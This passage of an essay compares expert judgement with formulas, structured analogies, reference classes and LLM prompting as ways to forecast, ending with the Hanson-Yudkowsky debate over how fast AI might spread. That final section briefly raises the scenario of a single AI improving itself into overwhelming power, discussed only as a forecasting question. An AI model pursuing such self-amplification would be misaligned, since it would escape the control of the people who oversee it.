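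Somebody still has to choose the features, and experts seem to be good at that. Dawes thought the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a 1972 study, Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. They rated each sample on nine characteristics and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but when Einhorn combined the nine ratings in a formula, they modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had noticed the relevant features but lost that information when they combined them into an overall rating.

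### More pages about one patient

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp tested how extra detail affects experts' judgement. He gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists and a larger number of psychology students, the real case history of a man he called Joseph Kidd. They read it in four instalments. The first was a few lines about Kidd's present situation, and the rest covered his childhood, his education, and his time in the army and afterwards. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely they were to be right.

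| | After the first instalment | After the last |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 26% | 28% |
| Answers they expected to be correct | 33% | 53% |

Guessing would have produced 20%. The readers began slightly overconfident and ended up expecting to be right almost twice as often as they were.

Oskamp's study used only one patient, Kidd, who may have been unusually misleading. Another patient's history might have contained a clue that settled most of the questions. But Tsai and colleagues, in later experiments with a different task, also found that confidence grew faster than accuracy. Oskamp's readers are more like someone writing a feature-rich analogy than most participants in these experiments are, because they were building a coherent story about a single case. Each new fact about Kidd probably fitted the picture they already had, and so seemed to confirm it.

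### The professor with the broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of a detail that should overrule a formula. A certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so the formula gives a 90% chance that he'll go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this would rightly put the chance close to zero, even though the formula doesn't account for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things. He asked whether they are right often enough when they say a case is different, and we can count how often they are. With a yes-or-no forecast, overriding the formula helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides.

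Suppose a formula gets 700 out of 1,000 cases right but is always wrong on the 20 that involve a real broken leg. An expert who reverses only those 20 forecasts raises the score to 720. If the expert also mistakes 100 ordinary cases for broken legs, the formula would have been right in about 71 of them and wrong in 29. Reversing those forecasts causes a net loss of 42, and the score falls to 678. With 20 real exceptions, the expert beats the formula only by raising fewer than about 47 false alarms.

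An expert could exceed that number by knowing more about each case, because every extra fact is another that might look decisive. If each irrelevant fact has a 5% chance of looking like a broken leg, an expert who knows three such facts about each case will find at least one broken leg in 14% of cases, while an expert who knows thirty will find at least one in 79%.

Experience often fails to correct this. Dawes and colleagues point out that explaining an outcome is a different task from predicting it. When we know that a business failed, we can pick out the quarrel between its founders. We don't see the businesses that did well even though their founders quarrelled, so the quarrel seems more predictive than it was. People also tend to remember exceptions, such as the student with poor test scores who became a fine scientist. Dawes adds that some predictions are self-fulfilling. A waiter who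 expects a small tip from a table may give it worse service and get a small tip as a result.

In studies that let experts see a formula's answer and then change it, the experts usually made it less accurate. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen told people that the player whose team finished higher in the league had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award 70% of the time, then asked them to pick the winners for particular years. Participants who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they ignored the rule more often. Neither group did as well as the rule alone would have. Goldberg found a similar result for psychiatric diagnoses in 1968. Dawes and colleagues acknowledged in 1993 that few tasks had been tested.

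Dawes also ran a covert test at the University of Oregon. The psychology department had decided to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff, and he told his colleagues they would see only those who had passed. He then slipped in applicants from below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of them highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For every special strength below the cutoff, some applicant above it had a comparable one.

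Courts have provided larger tests since then. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When overruling it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% were more accurate, and they seemed to rely more on relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who more often went against job test results hired workers who left sooner.

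The 10% of good judges show that real broken legs exist and that some people can recognise them. Human discretion is also more valuable when the formula is faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a comparison in which a widely used risk tool made more mistakes than judges deciding alone and recommended cash bail too readily. The review also notes that judges tend to give too much weight to whatever stands out. Whether people should be able to overrule a formula seems to depend on how good the formula is and whether anyone has recorded their overrides.

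### When experts deserve trust

The psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying experts who do well. He and two colleagues found that commanders of firefighting crews rarely compared options. The commanders recognised a situation as familiar, thought of one course of action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Detailed interviews uncovered the signs they were using. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

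Klein and Kahneman, a longtime sceptic of expert intuition, set out to argue about when to trust it and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that intuition is worth trusting when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* adds that the learning requires prompt and accurate feedback. Chess meets these conditions, and researchers estimate that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns after about a decade of serious play. According to Collins's *Expertise*, the stock market doesn't meet them, because prices already reflect most of what an investor could learn from public information.

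An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which situation they are in. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues or their history of good results, and seldom test them against a formula that uses the same information. So we know that the nurses noticed real signs, but not whether they combined those signs better than a checklist would. The researchers wrote the signs down and taught them to new nurses, which somewhat resembles what Dawes recommended for pathologists.

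Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, defends human judgement on different grounds. He and his colleagues argue that people often use simple rules of thumb, and that these work well. One such rule is Take the Best. To judge which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, a person using it compares them on the single most predictive feature, say attendance, and moves to the next feature only if the schools are tied. In a 1999 comparison across twenty subjects, from dropout rates to the fertility of fish, Take the Best matched or beat multiple regression, depending on how they were tested. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites similar findings from medicine by Marewski and Gigerenzer.

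The statistician's notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) reports some difficulty in reconciling this with Meehl's results. If people are so good at using simple rules, it is odd that clinicians keep predicting less accurately than those rules do. The page suggests that clinicians may not really know which facts influence them. But part of the conflict disappears because Take the Best, written down and applied the same way every time, is itself a mechanical rule. Its success is evidence for using very few features, not for weighing twenty of them by intuition.

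### From patients to technologies

The formulas in these studies drew on many similar cases, which no forecast of AI's spread can do. Burgess had records of about a thousand prisoners from one state, and Goldberg had 861 psychiatric patients who had all taken the same test. The next prisoner or patient was usually much like the earlier ones. An analyst with forty technologies has far fewer cases, spread over two centuries and very different economies. Even in medicine, Recht warns, formulas lose accuracy within years as the population changes, and if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the formula nor the clinician can predict them reliably. So these comparisons don't show that a fitted formula would predict the spread of AI better than a historian.

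They don't help the historian much either. Some people argue that base rates don't apply to AI because it is unlike any earlier technology. Hill's answer applies to them too. If AI is too different for us to learn from forty technologies, it's also too different for us to learn from the electric motor. Dawes also considered the objection that his studies covered only short-term outcomes, such as grades. He replied that the distant future is harder to predict by any method, and that nobody had given a reason to think intuition would lose less accuracy than a formula.

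Forecasters also lack the kind of practice that makes a good fire commander. They can study many technologies, but they already know how each one turned out, and they learn the outcome of a thirty-year forecast only once or twice in a career. A forecaster who feels that the motor is the right comparison for AI may be sincere and still be wrong, as Kahneman was when he felt confident about his officer candidates.

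Broken-leg exceptions are the hardest part of this research to apply to technology forecasts. A forecaster who starts from the base rate for past technologies might say that AI will spread faster because it reaches users over existing networks. That could well be a real exception, since it removes an obstacle that held the motor back. But Meehl would have asked how often forecasters had been right about such exceptions before, and nobody seems to have kept that record for technologies. Forecasters could start one with shorter-term forecasts by writing down the base rate, their adjusted estimate and the reason for the adjustment, then checking later which number was closer.

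People can detect inconsistency, however, without knowing any outcomes. The analyst could write short descriptions of thirty imaginary technologies, estimate how long each would take to spread, then repeat the estimates a month later in a different order. If the two estimates for the same description typically differ by ten years, a forecast of thirty years for AI contains at least that much noise. Choosing a few features and fixed weights beforehand would remove this noise, even if the analyst has no data to fit the weights. But it wouldn't show whether costly infrastructure slows a technology down or speeds it up, and an equal-weight score that gets the direction wrong will repeat that error in every forecast.

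## Do analogies improve forecasts when they are tested?

Researchers had compared experts with formulas for decades before anyone published a careful test of forecasting by analogy. In the early 2000s, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong looked for such a test by searching academic databases and writing to more than 800 people on two mailing lists for forecasting and decision research. They found very little. In one marketing study, a structured method for using analogies predicted the sales of two promoted products no better than an experienced buyer did. So Green and Armstrong ran their own test.

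### Eight disguised conflicts

For *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts and disguised them where an expert might have known the outcome. They threw out eight responses from experts who recognised a conflict anyway. Their procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator describes the conflict briefly and neutrally, and lists the possible outcomes.
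2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each case and the conflict, rates the overall similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened in that case.
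5. The administrator derives a forecast from these answers by a fixed rule. In this study, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

One completed form compared a hostile takeover bid for a phone company with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover best fitted the outcome "sale at about the original offer price", so the rule gave that as the forecast for the phone company.

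Other experts picked an outcome by unaided judgement. The table shows how often each method was right:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a phone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Athletes threaten to strike for 55% of revenues | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| An employee contests the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
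| A manufacturer considers an expensive new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| An appliance maker proposes a new deal to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries quarrel over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses threaten more strikes over pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

Unaided experts did barely better than chance. Structured analogies did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts, which would be fairly unlikely by luck (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). The dam conflict has a large effect on the average. Without it, accuracy is 39% for structured analogies and 29% for unaided experts, which is still a useful improvement.

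A more serious problem is that Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. The analogies form took more work, so fewer experts returned it, and most of the later invitations asked for that version. The experts who completed it may have been keener or better informed. Another 44 forecasts came from experts who tried to think of analogies and couldn't. Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided, so everyone left in the analogies group knew of at least one similar case. The 44 forecasts were slightly more accurate than the other unaided ones, however, so including them didn't make unaided forecasting look worse.

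### Is one recalled case enough?

A feature-rich analogy usually rests on a single source case, so the experts who recalled only one are the most relevant here. The rule was right for 38% of them, while experts who looked for analogies and found none were right 34% of the time, so a single case seems to have added little.

Green and Armstrong suspected that people left to themselves find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. Their example is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which officials considered the most comparable port. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

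A later test involved experts who mostly recalled one case or none. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government programmes in a European country. One gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement and twenty recalled and rated analogies before making their own forecasts. Ten used the Delphi method, in which people forecast separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The last five met in a restaurant, shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true answer:

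| Question | True answer | Unaided | Analogies | Delphi | Restaurant group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students who bought a laptop | 87% | 12% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| Weeks until half of the students had joined | 3.5 | 214% | 146% | 111% | 71% |
| Share of parents trained | 52% | 47% | 41% | 27% | 5% |
| Share of parents certified | 31% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 36% |
| Share of parents who took subsidised broadband | 15% | 146% | 191% | 167% | 100% |
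| Average | | 95% | 87% | 69% | 43% |

The analogies group did slightly better than the unaided group on average, but only because of the question about weeks. On the other four questions, its average error was 72%, compared with 65% for the unaided group. The test had five questions and twenty people in each group, so it is weak evidence either way.

The restaurant group did much better, and it recalled three analogies for one programme and four for the other. But all five members had a high level of expertise, and the comparison favours any group that gives a single answer. Nikolopoulos and colleagues scored the restaurant group on its one agreed forecast and the people working alone on their individual errors. If the truth is 50%, and half of a panel says 40% while the other half says 60%, each person is wrong by ten points but their average is exactly right. Some of the group's advantage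 therefore probably came from combining opinions rather than from analogies.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami repeated three of the four methods, with 55 "semi-experts" making forecasts about a disguised space mission. Analogies again beat unaided judgement, and groups that pooled their analogies did better still. This was only one project, and Nikolopoulos was also an author. Litsiou and colleagues cite a review by Green and Armstrong in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40% across ten comparisons. The reduction in Green and Armstrong's own study of conflicts was 21%.

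Professional forecasters may lean on single precedents without being told to. Goetzmann, Watanabe and Watanabe (2022), in *Evidence on Retrieved Context*, used a survey that has asked economists for predictions twice a year since 1948. For each survey, the researchers found the earlier half-year that most resembled recent conditions in share prices, industrial production and inflation. Economists tended to forecast higher share prices if shares had risen after the matching period. The effect was small, and in data up to 2007, ten extra percentage points of growth after the match went with a forecast about 0.4 points higher. The effect seemed stronger among the most pessimistic and most optimistic forecasts, but that difference was statistically marginal.

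The study provides evidence about how economists form their forecasts, but it didn't test whether the precedents made those forecasts more accurate. Goetzmann and colleagues also concede that the closest match on three variables may not be the most relevant one.

### The closest of several, or all of them?

Experts in the conflict study who recalled two or more analogies forecast correctly 56% of the time. Accuracy was 60% when they also had direct experience of the top-rated case, personally or through someone close to them, but that figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

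It is tempting to conclude that several cases work better than one because their accidents average out. But the rule didn't average anything. Unless there was a tie, it used only the top-rated case, however many the expert had listed. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of using all 210 analogies:

| Rule | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|
| Use the top-rated analogy | 46% |
| Choose the outcome with the most analogies | 40% |
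| Choose the outcome with the highest total similarity rating | 39% |
| Divide the analogies among outcomes by their share of the ratings | 40% |
| Divide them by the average rating for each outcome | 39% |

Green and Armstrong chose the winning rule before testing its accuracy, so they didn't pick the best of five after seeing the results. The difference is small for eight conflicts, but it goes against the advice to pool.

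There are two likely reasons why a second analogy helped even though the rule ignored it. The best of three recalled cases will usually be a closer match than the only case someone can think of. And people who can recall three cases may know more about conflicts. The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned experts to recall one case or three.

The result is compatible with the bias-variance trade-off, because an expert's second and third analogies may be much worse than the first. In the takeover example, those were the mergers rated 4 and 3. An analyst who picks twenty past technologies by a rule, and keeps only those with a relevant feature, isn't adding progressively worse cases.

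Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer favour a similarity-weighted average, which also pools many cases. But other people can supply and rate those cases, so the forecast depends less on what one expert remembers.

### Letting the rule decide

Experts in the conflict study also made their own predictions after rating their analogies. They were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule and 32% for unaided experts. If we take these numbers at face value, most of the improvement came before anyone applied the rule.

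The rule helped most in the 22 cases where experts disagreed with their own analogies. The experts were right in 25% of these cases, while the rule would have been right in 45%. The difference is only four or five forecasts, but it fits the earlier research on people who override formulas. The policy experts in Nikolopoulos and colleagues' study also made the final forecasts themselves, which may be one reason analogies helped them so little.

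In the conflict study, more experienced experts did not forecast better. People with at least five years in conflict management made 21% fewer errors than chance, and people with less experience made 26% fewer. First-hand knowledge of a particular past case seems to have been more useful than a long career.

### Counting how past projects turned out

Reference class forecasting bases a prediction on the record of a whole class of cases instead of the closest one. Its best-known story comes from Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member estimated how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague who knew the field how similar teams had fared. The colleague said that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less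 than seven years. He also thought that this team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

The colleague already had this information when he made his first estimate but left it out. But he recalled the comparison projects from memory, and one success can't show how often the method works.

The only relevant experiment that Green and Armstrong found in their search came closer to a test. In 1994, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long a computer assignment would take, and most were too optimistic. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less so, particularly if they also described how the past tasks related to the present one. People who did both were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. So recalling cases can help when people are biased in a known direction and have plenty of experience with the same kind of task.

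Large construction projects also have a known bias toward delays and overspending. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, quoted by Litsiou and colleagues, write that big investments completed on time and within budget are "probably the exception rather than the rule". Planners can correct a budget with a method Budzier describes in *Challenges, Causes, Cures*. They collect the overruns of similar projects, decide what risk of overspending they can accept, and use the past overruns to work out how much to add to the budget.

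Suppose, for example, that ten past railways went over budget by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 120%, and that a new railway has a planned cost of $100 million. Five of the ten went over by 20% or less, so if the new railway's owners add 20% to its budget, the estimated risk of an overrun is 50%. To reduce the risk to 20%, they have to add 50% and budget $150 million.

The planners don't need to know which past railway most resembles theirs, or why any of them went over budget. But they do need to know that the ten railways are comparable, and ten is a small sample for estimating the risk of a very large overrun. Kahneman has called the advice to forecast this way the most important for improving accuracy. His reasons are good, but his endorsement isn't a test of the method. A full test would compare the corrected budgets of new projects with their final costs.

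### Comparison classes in forecasting tournaments

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community's research agency between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to find a reference class and to follow other principles, such as averaging several estimates. Trained forecasters had errors 6% to 12% lower than untrained ones, depending on the year.

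The random assignment makes this good evidence that the course worked, but it doesn't show that comparison classes were the reason. In the first year, the team also tested a course on imagining scenarios and questioning assumptions, whose listed steps didn't include comparison classes. That course reduced errors by 11%, compared with 10% for the course that taught comparison classes.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Only comparison classes had a statistically significant link with better accuracy. The average error score was 0.17 when forecasters ticked that box, compared with 0.42 for all explanations with any box ticked. But the use of comparison classes was not randomly assigned, and forecasters who look one up may also be more careful in other ways.

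In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) call this evidence "far from decisive" because people often misreport how they reached a judgement. They trained a program to detect comparison classes in what forecasters had written. On a question about North Korean missiles, one forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, and the researchers count this second statement as a comparison class.

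Forecasters who wrote more like the second one were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project and 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament. Forecasters who wrote longer explanations were also more accurate, but that correlation was weaker. Ticking the box correlated only 0.29 with what the program found in the text, so the doubts about self-reports were justified.

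A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The program also searched for words such as "last", "year" and "average", so it may have given high scores to any use of figures. Karvetski and colleagues add that a crude comparison class can group cases that don't belong together, and that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes produce a more accurate forecast than the class does.

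Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews this research and finds strong support for using comparison classes. One argument relies on an earlier tournament, from 1987 to 2003, in which simple rules that extended existing trends predicted better than all the human experts. This result is weaker evidence for comparison classes than for simple rules, because a trend can come entirely from the case being forecast.

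Kokotajlo also notes that Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, recommends starting from a comparison class and then adjusting for the details of the case. The project's combined forecasts, which drew on people who reasoned in many different ways, did at least as well as its best individual forecasters. The tournament therefore suggests considering details second, and gives no reason to ignore them. Most of its questions covered less than a year, far less than a thirty-year forecast about AI.

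### Asking language models for a base rate

Researchers can give a language model the same question many times and change only the instructions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, did this with 38 prompts, four models from 2024 and 100 questions about events after the models' training. The models' average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.23, when answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four of the prompts concerned past cases:

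| Added instruction | Change in squared error, main analysis | Change, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 | −0.007 |

All four changes were improvements, but none was statistically significant in the main analysis. The first two were significant in the simpler analysis, which makes the results look more certain than they are because it ignores that forecasts on the same question tend to be wrong together. In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the better prompts and added two models trained to reason at length before answering, but no combination reliably helped.

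Base rates again did slightly better than analogies, but the differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Analogies also had little scope to help with some questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December than a week earlier. The models may already have been thinking of past cases without being told to, in which case the instruction would change little. Newer models might respond differently.

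### The number of matching features

These studies best support looking beyond the first case that comes to mind, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Using a fixed rule probably adds a little, mainly by stopping experts from overruling their own evidence. Recalling any cases seems to help when people are predictably overoptimistic, as they are about deadlines, but recalling one case has shown little benefit for other forecasts.

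None of these studies varied how many features the source and the target shared. Experts in the conflict study listed similarities and differences for each analogy, but Green and Armstrong used only the overall rating. An expert could give a 9 to a case with one decisive similarity and a 5 to a case with a dozen trivial ones. The policy study found somewhat lower errors among experts who rated their analogies highly, but those ratings don't measure the number of shared features either. Gilovich did add irrelevant similarities to a crisis, and they changed students' advice, but the crisis was invented, so there was no outcome to show whether the advice got worse.

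The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could describe a past technology without naming it and ask people to estimate how long it took to spread. Everyone would also learn how long a second technology took to spread, but some people, chosen at random, would read two true similarities between the technologies, while others would read five or ten. The researchers could use records of many other technologies to decide which similarities were relevant, then add relevant ones for some readers and irrelevant ones for others. They would measure both accuracy and confidence, and repeat the test with many pairs of technologies, including pairs in which one spread much faster than the other. Otherwise, a longer list could seem to improve forecasts just because it made people trust a comparison that happened to give the right answer.

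## Can a reference class help when nothing like AI has happened before?

If matching on many details overfits the past, a forecaster can instead count how often an outcome occurred in a broad class of past cases. But AI may be too new to belong in any such class, in which case the resulting percentage would be based on another loose analogy.

Even a familiar event belongs to many classes with different base rates, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Part of the difficulty of finding a reference class for AI would therefore remain even if AI were not new.

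### One technology, many base rates

Suppose that 24 of the analyst's forty past technologies took more than twenty years to reach half of all firms. The analyst could put AI in any of these classes (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Technologies | Slow to spread | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industrial technologies | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Those that serve almost every industry | 10 | 8 | 80% |
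| Those that reach users over existing networks | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Those that do both | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Those that do both and can perform intellectual work unaided | 0 | 0 | None |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rules out the last two rows, but it doesn't help the analyst choose between the classes that give 80% and 25%, because neither contains the other.

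The analyst can combine them instead. Before we look at any features, the odds of a slow spread are 24 to 16, or 1.5. Serving almost every industry is 2.67 times as common among slow technologies as among fast ones (8 of 24 compared with 2 of 16). Using existing networks is 0.222 times as common (2 of 24 compared with 6 of 16). Multiplying gives odds of 1.5 × 2.67 × 0.222 = 0.89, or a 47% chance of a slow spread. This assumes the two features are unrelated among slow technologies, and also among fast ones.

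This doesn't work for the last row. None of the forty technologies could perform intellectual work unaided, so the records don't show whether that ability speeds up adoption. The analyst has to assume that it makes no difference or find a reason elsewhere to think it does.

Kahneman called forecasting from a class of similar cases the *outside view*, and reasoning about the particulars of a case the *inside view*. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Plato and Phaecrinon argue about whether the outside view can tell us anything about death. Plato takes the outside view and argues that death follows life as sleep follows waking, so the living must come from the dead as waking comes from sleep. Phaecrinon asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight itself the next day. Plato answers that life obviously belongs with the cyclical processes,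 and that anyone who points out differences is making excuses, like a manager who insists that this software project will finish on time.

Phaecrinon accepts that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, because the task changes little from year to year. But he thinks it fails when people can't agree on which resemblance matters, since neither side can show that the other has chosen the wrong class.

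### Hanson's growth modes

Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue in response to Robin Hanson, who had put AI in a class with the beginnings of farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides human history into eras of roughly steady growth, or growth modes:

| Era | Time to double | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 9 |
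| Farming | About 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

(The figures for hunting and gathering measure population, because there was little else to measure.)

Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. If another transition follows the same pattern, the world economy will start to double every few weeks or months. Hanson wrote "a week to a month", though dividing a doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months. He thought machines able to do most human work were the most likely cause, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

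Hanson's estimates of when the transition will come range from "overdue" to about 2150, depending on his growth model and what he compares our era with. The earlier human eras lasted seven and nine doublings, and ours has already lasted ten, so by that comparison the next transition seems overdue. If we compare our era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared, Hanson expects the transition around 2075. Ten years earlier, he had used a different model of growth, based on the supply of investment and the demand for it. According to the abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, that model suggested a wait of roughly another century and a half.

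In a LessWrong comment, Brian Holtz objected to a model of this kind because it draws on only two transitions in human history. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so a forecaster needs some model. That is true, but we can't learn much from two cases about how often such transitions happen or how large they tend to be. Hanson himself gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

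### Does the class assume the answer?

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which the two men argued about this in late 2008. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful by improving itself. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson argued partly from the earlier transitions. Farming and industry spread among many competitors, mainly, he thought, because information leaked easily from one group to another. He also gave the closest example he knew of a team that set out to improve its own tools. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically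 more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with an AI that could rewrite itself. He argued that Hanson had almost finished his argument just by using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI. Yudkowsky thought that the decision to group these things together depends on beliefs about what causes what. If he is right, forecasters need an inside view to choose the reference class for an outside view.

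His example was hemlock. We could predict that Socrates will die if he drinks it because other people who drank it have died. We could also predict it from what we know about his biochemistry and how one of the chemicals in hemlock affects nerves and muscles, even if nobody had ever drunk it. Only the second kind of reasoning works for something that has never happened.

Yudkowsky also distrusted extrapolating trends after their causes have changed. Moore's law, in the form he discussed, is the observation that computing power has doubled at regular intervals for decades. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, we would have little reason to expect the old doubling time. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

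Hanson and Yudkowsky even saw farming differently. Hanson saw it as a jump in the rate of growth. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the debate, focuses more on how settled farming led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. Someone who sees farming as a step towards writing would group it with different events than someone who sees it as a jump in growth.

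### Tested ideas or new ones?

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface resemblance. A hammer resembles a mask in colour and texture, he pointed out, and that resemblance is the right one for choosing wall decorations but useless for estimating how hard the hammer is to carry. Any comparison ignores some details, and we should ask whether it keeps the ones that matter for the purpose. Goodman made much the same point about luggage. Hanson had taken his abstractions from research on economic growth, where many people had spent decades testing them against data.

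Robin Hanson's best answer to Yudkowsky was that new theories are too easy to invent. We can't check a theory about the distant future, so we should use ideas that have already worked on things we know well. He called this "test near, apply far". For example, if someone explains how Einstein had his great insights, we should see whether the explanation also fits ordinary insights, because there are many more of those to check. Yudkowsky's account of self-improving minds hadn't passed any such test.

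Yudkowsky replied that a theory can fit the data even if the data don't support most of its claims. He had read growth theories in which people create new ideas by combining old ones three at a time. With 100 ideas there are 161,700 such combinations, far more than anyone can explore, so growth depends on how many people are exploring them. But any theory with more ideas than people to use them would fit the growth data equally well. The data therefore don't support the claim about combining ideas, which we would need to predict how quickly a machine could have new ideas.

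Applying a tested theory to AI also requires new assumptions. In 1998 Hanson wrote a growth model with machine workers that kept getting cheaper, but the model left out the possibility that they might think faster than people. Hanson explained that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour to cover both the number of workers and their speed. Yudkowsky answered that nine women can't have a baby in one month. He argued that a hundred times as many researchers won't achieve the same as researchers who have a hundred times as long, because each generation of ideas builds on the last. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed separately.

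Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do it. Yudkowsky also wondered how his own kind of causal reasoning had performed in the past when it conflicted with a trend, but he couldn't think of a case.

Yudkowsky seems right that we need causal beliefs to decide what belongs in a reference class. But his own causal story needed evidence just as much as Hanson's class did. Hanson came close to this view in a later comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, where he agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and said the key question is how well grounded the abstractions are.

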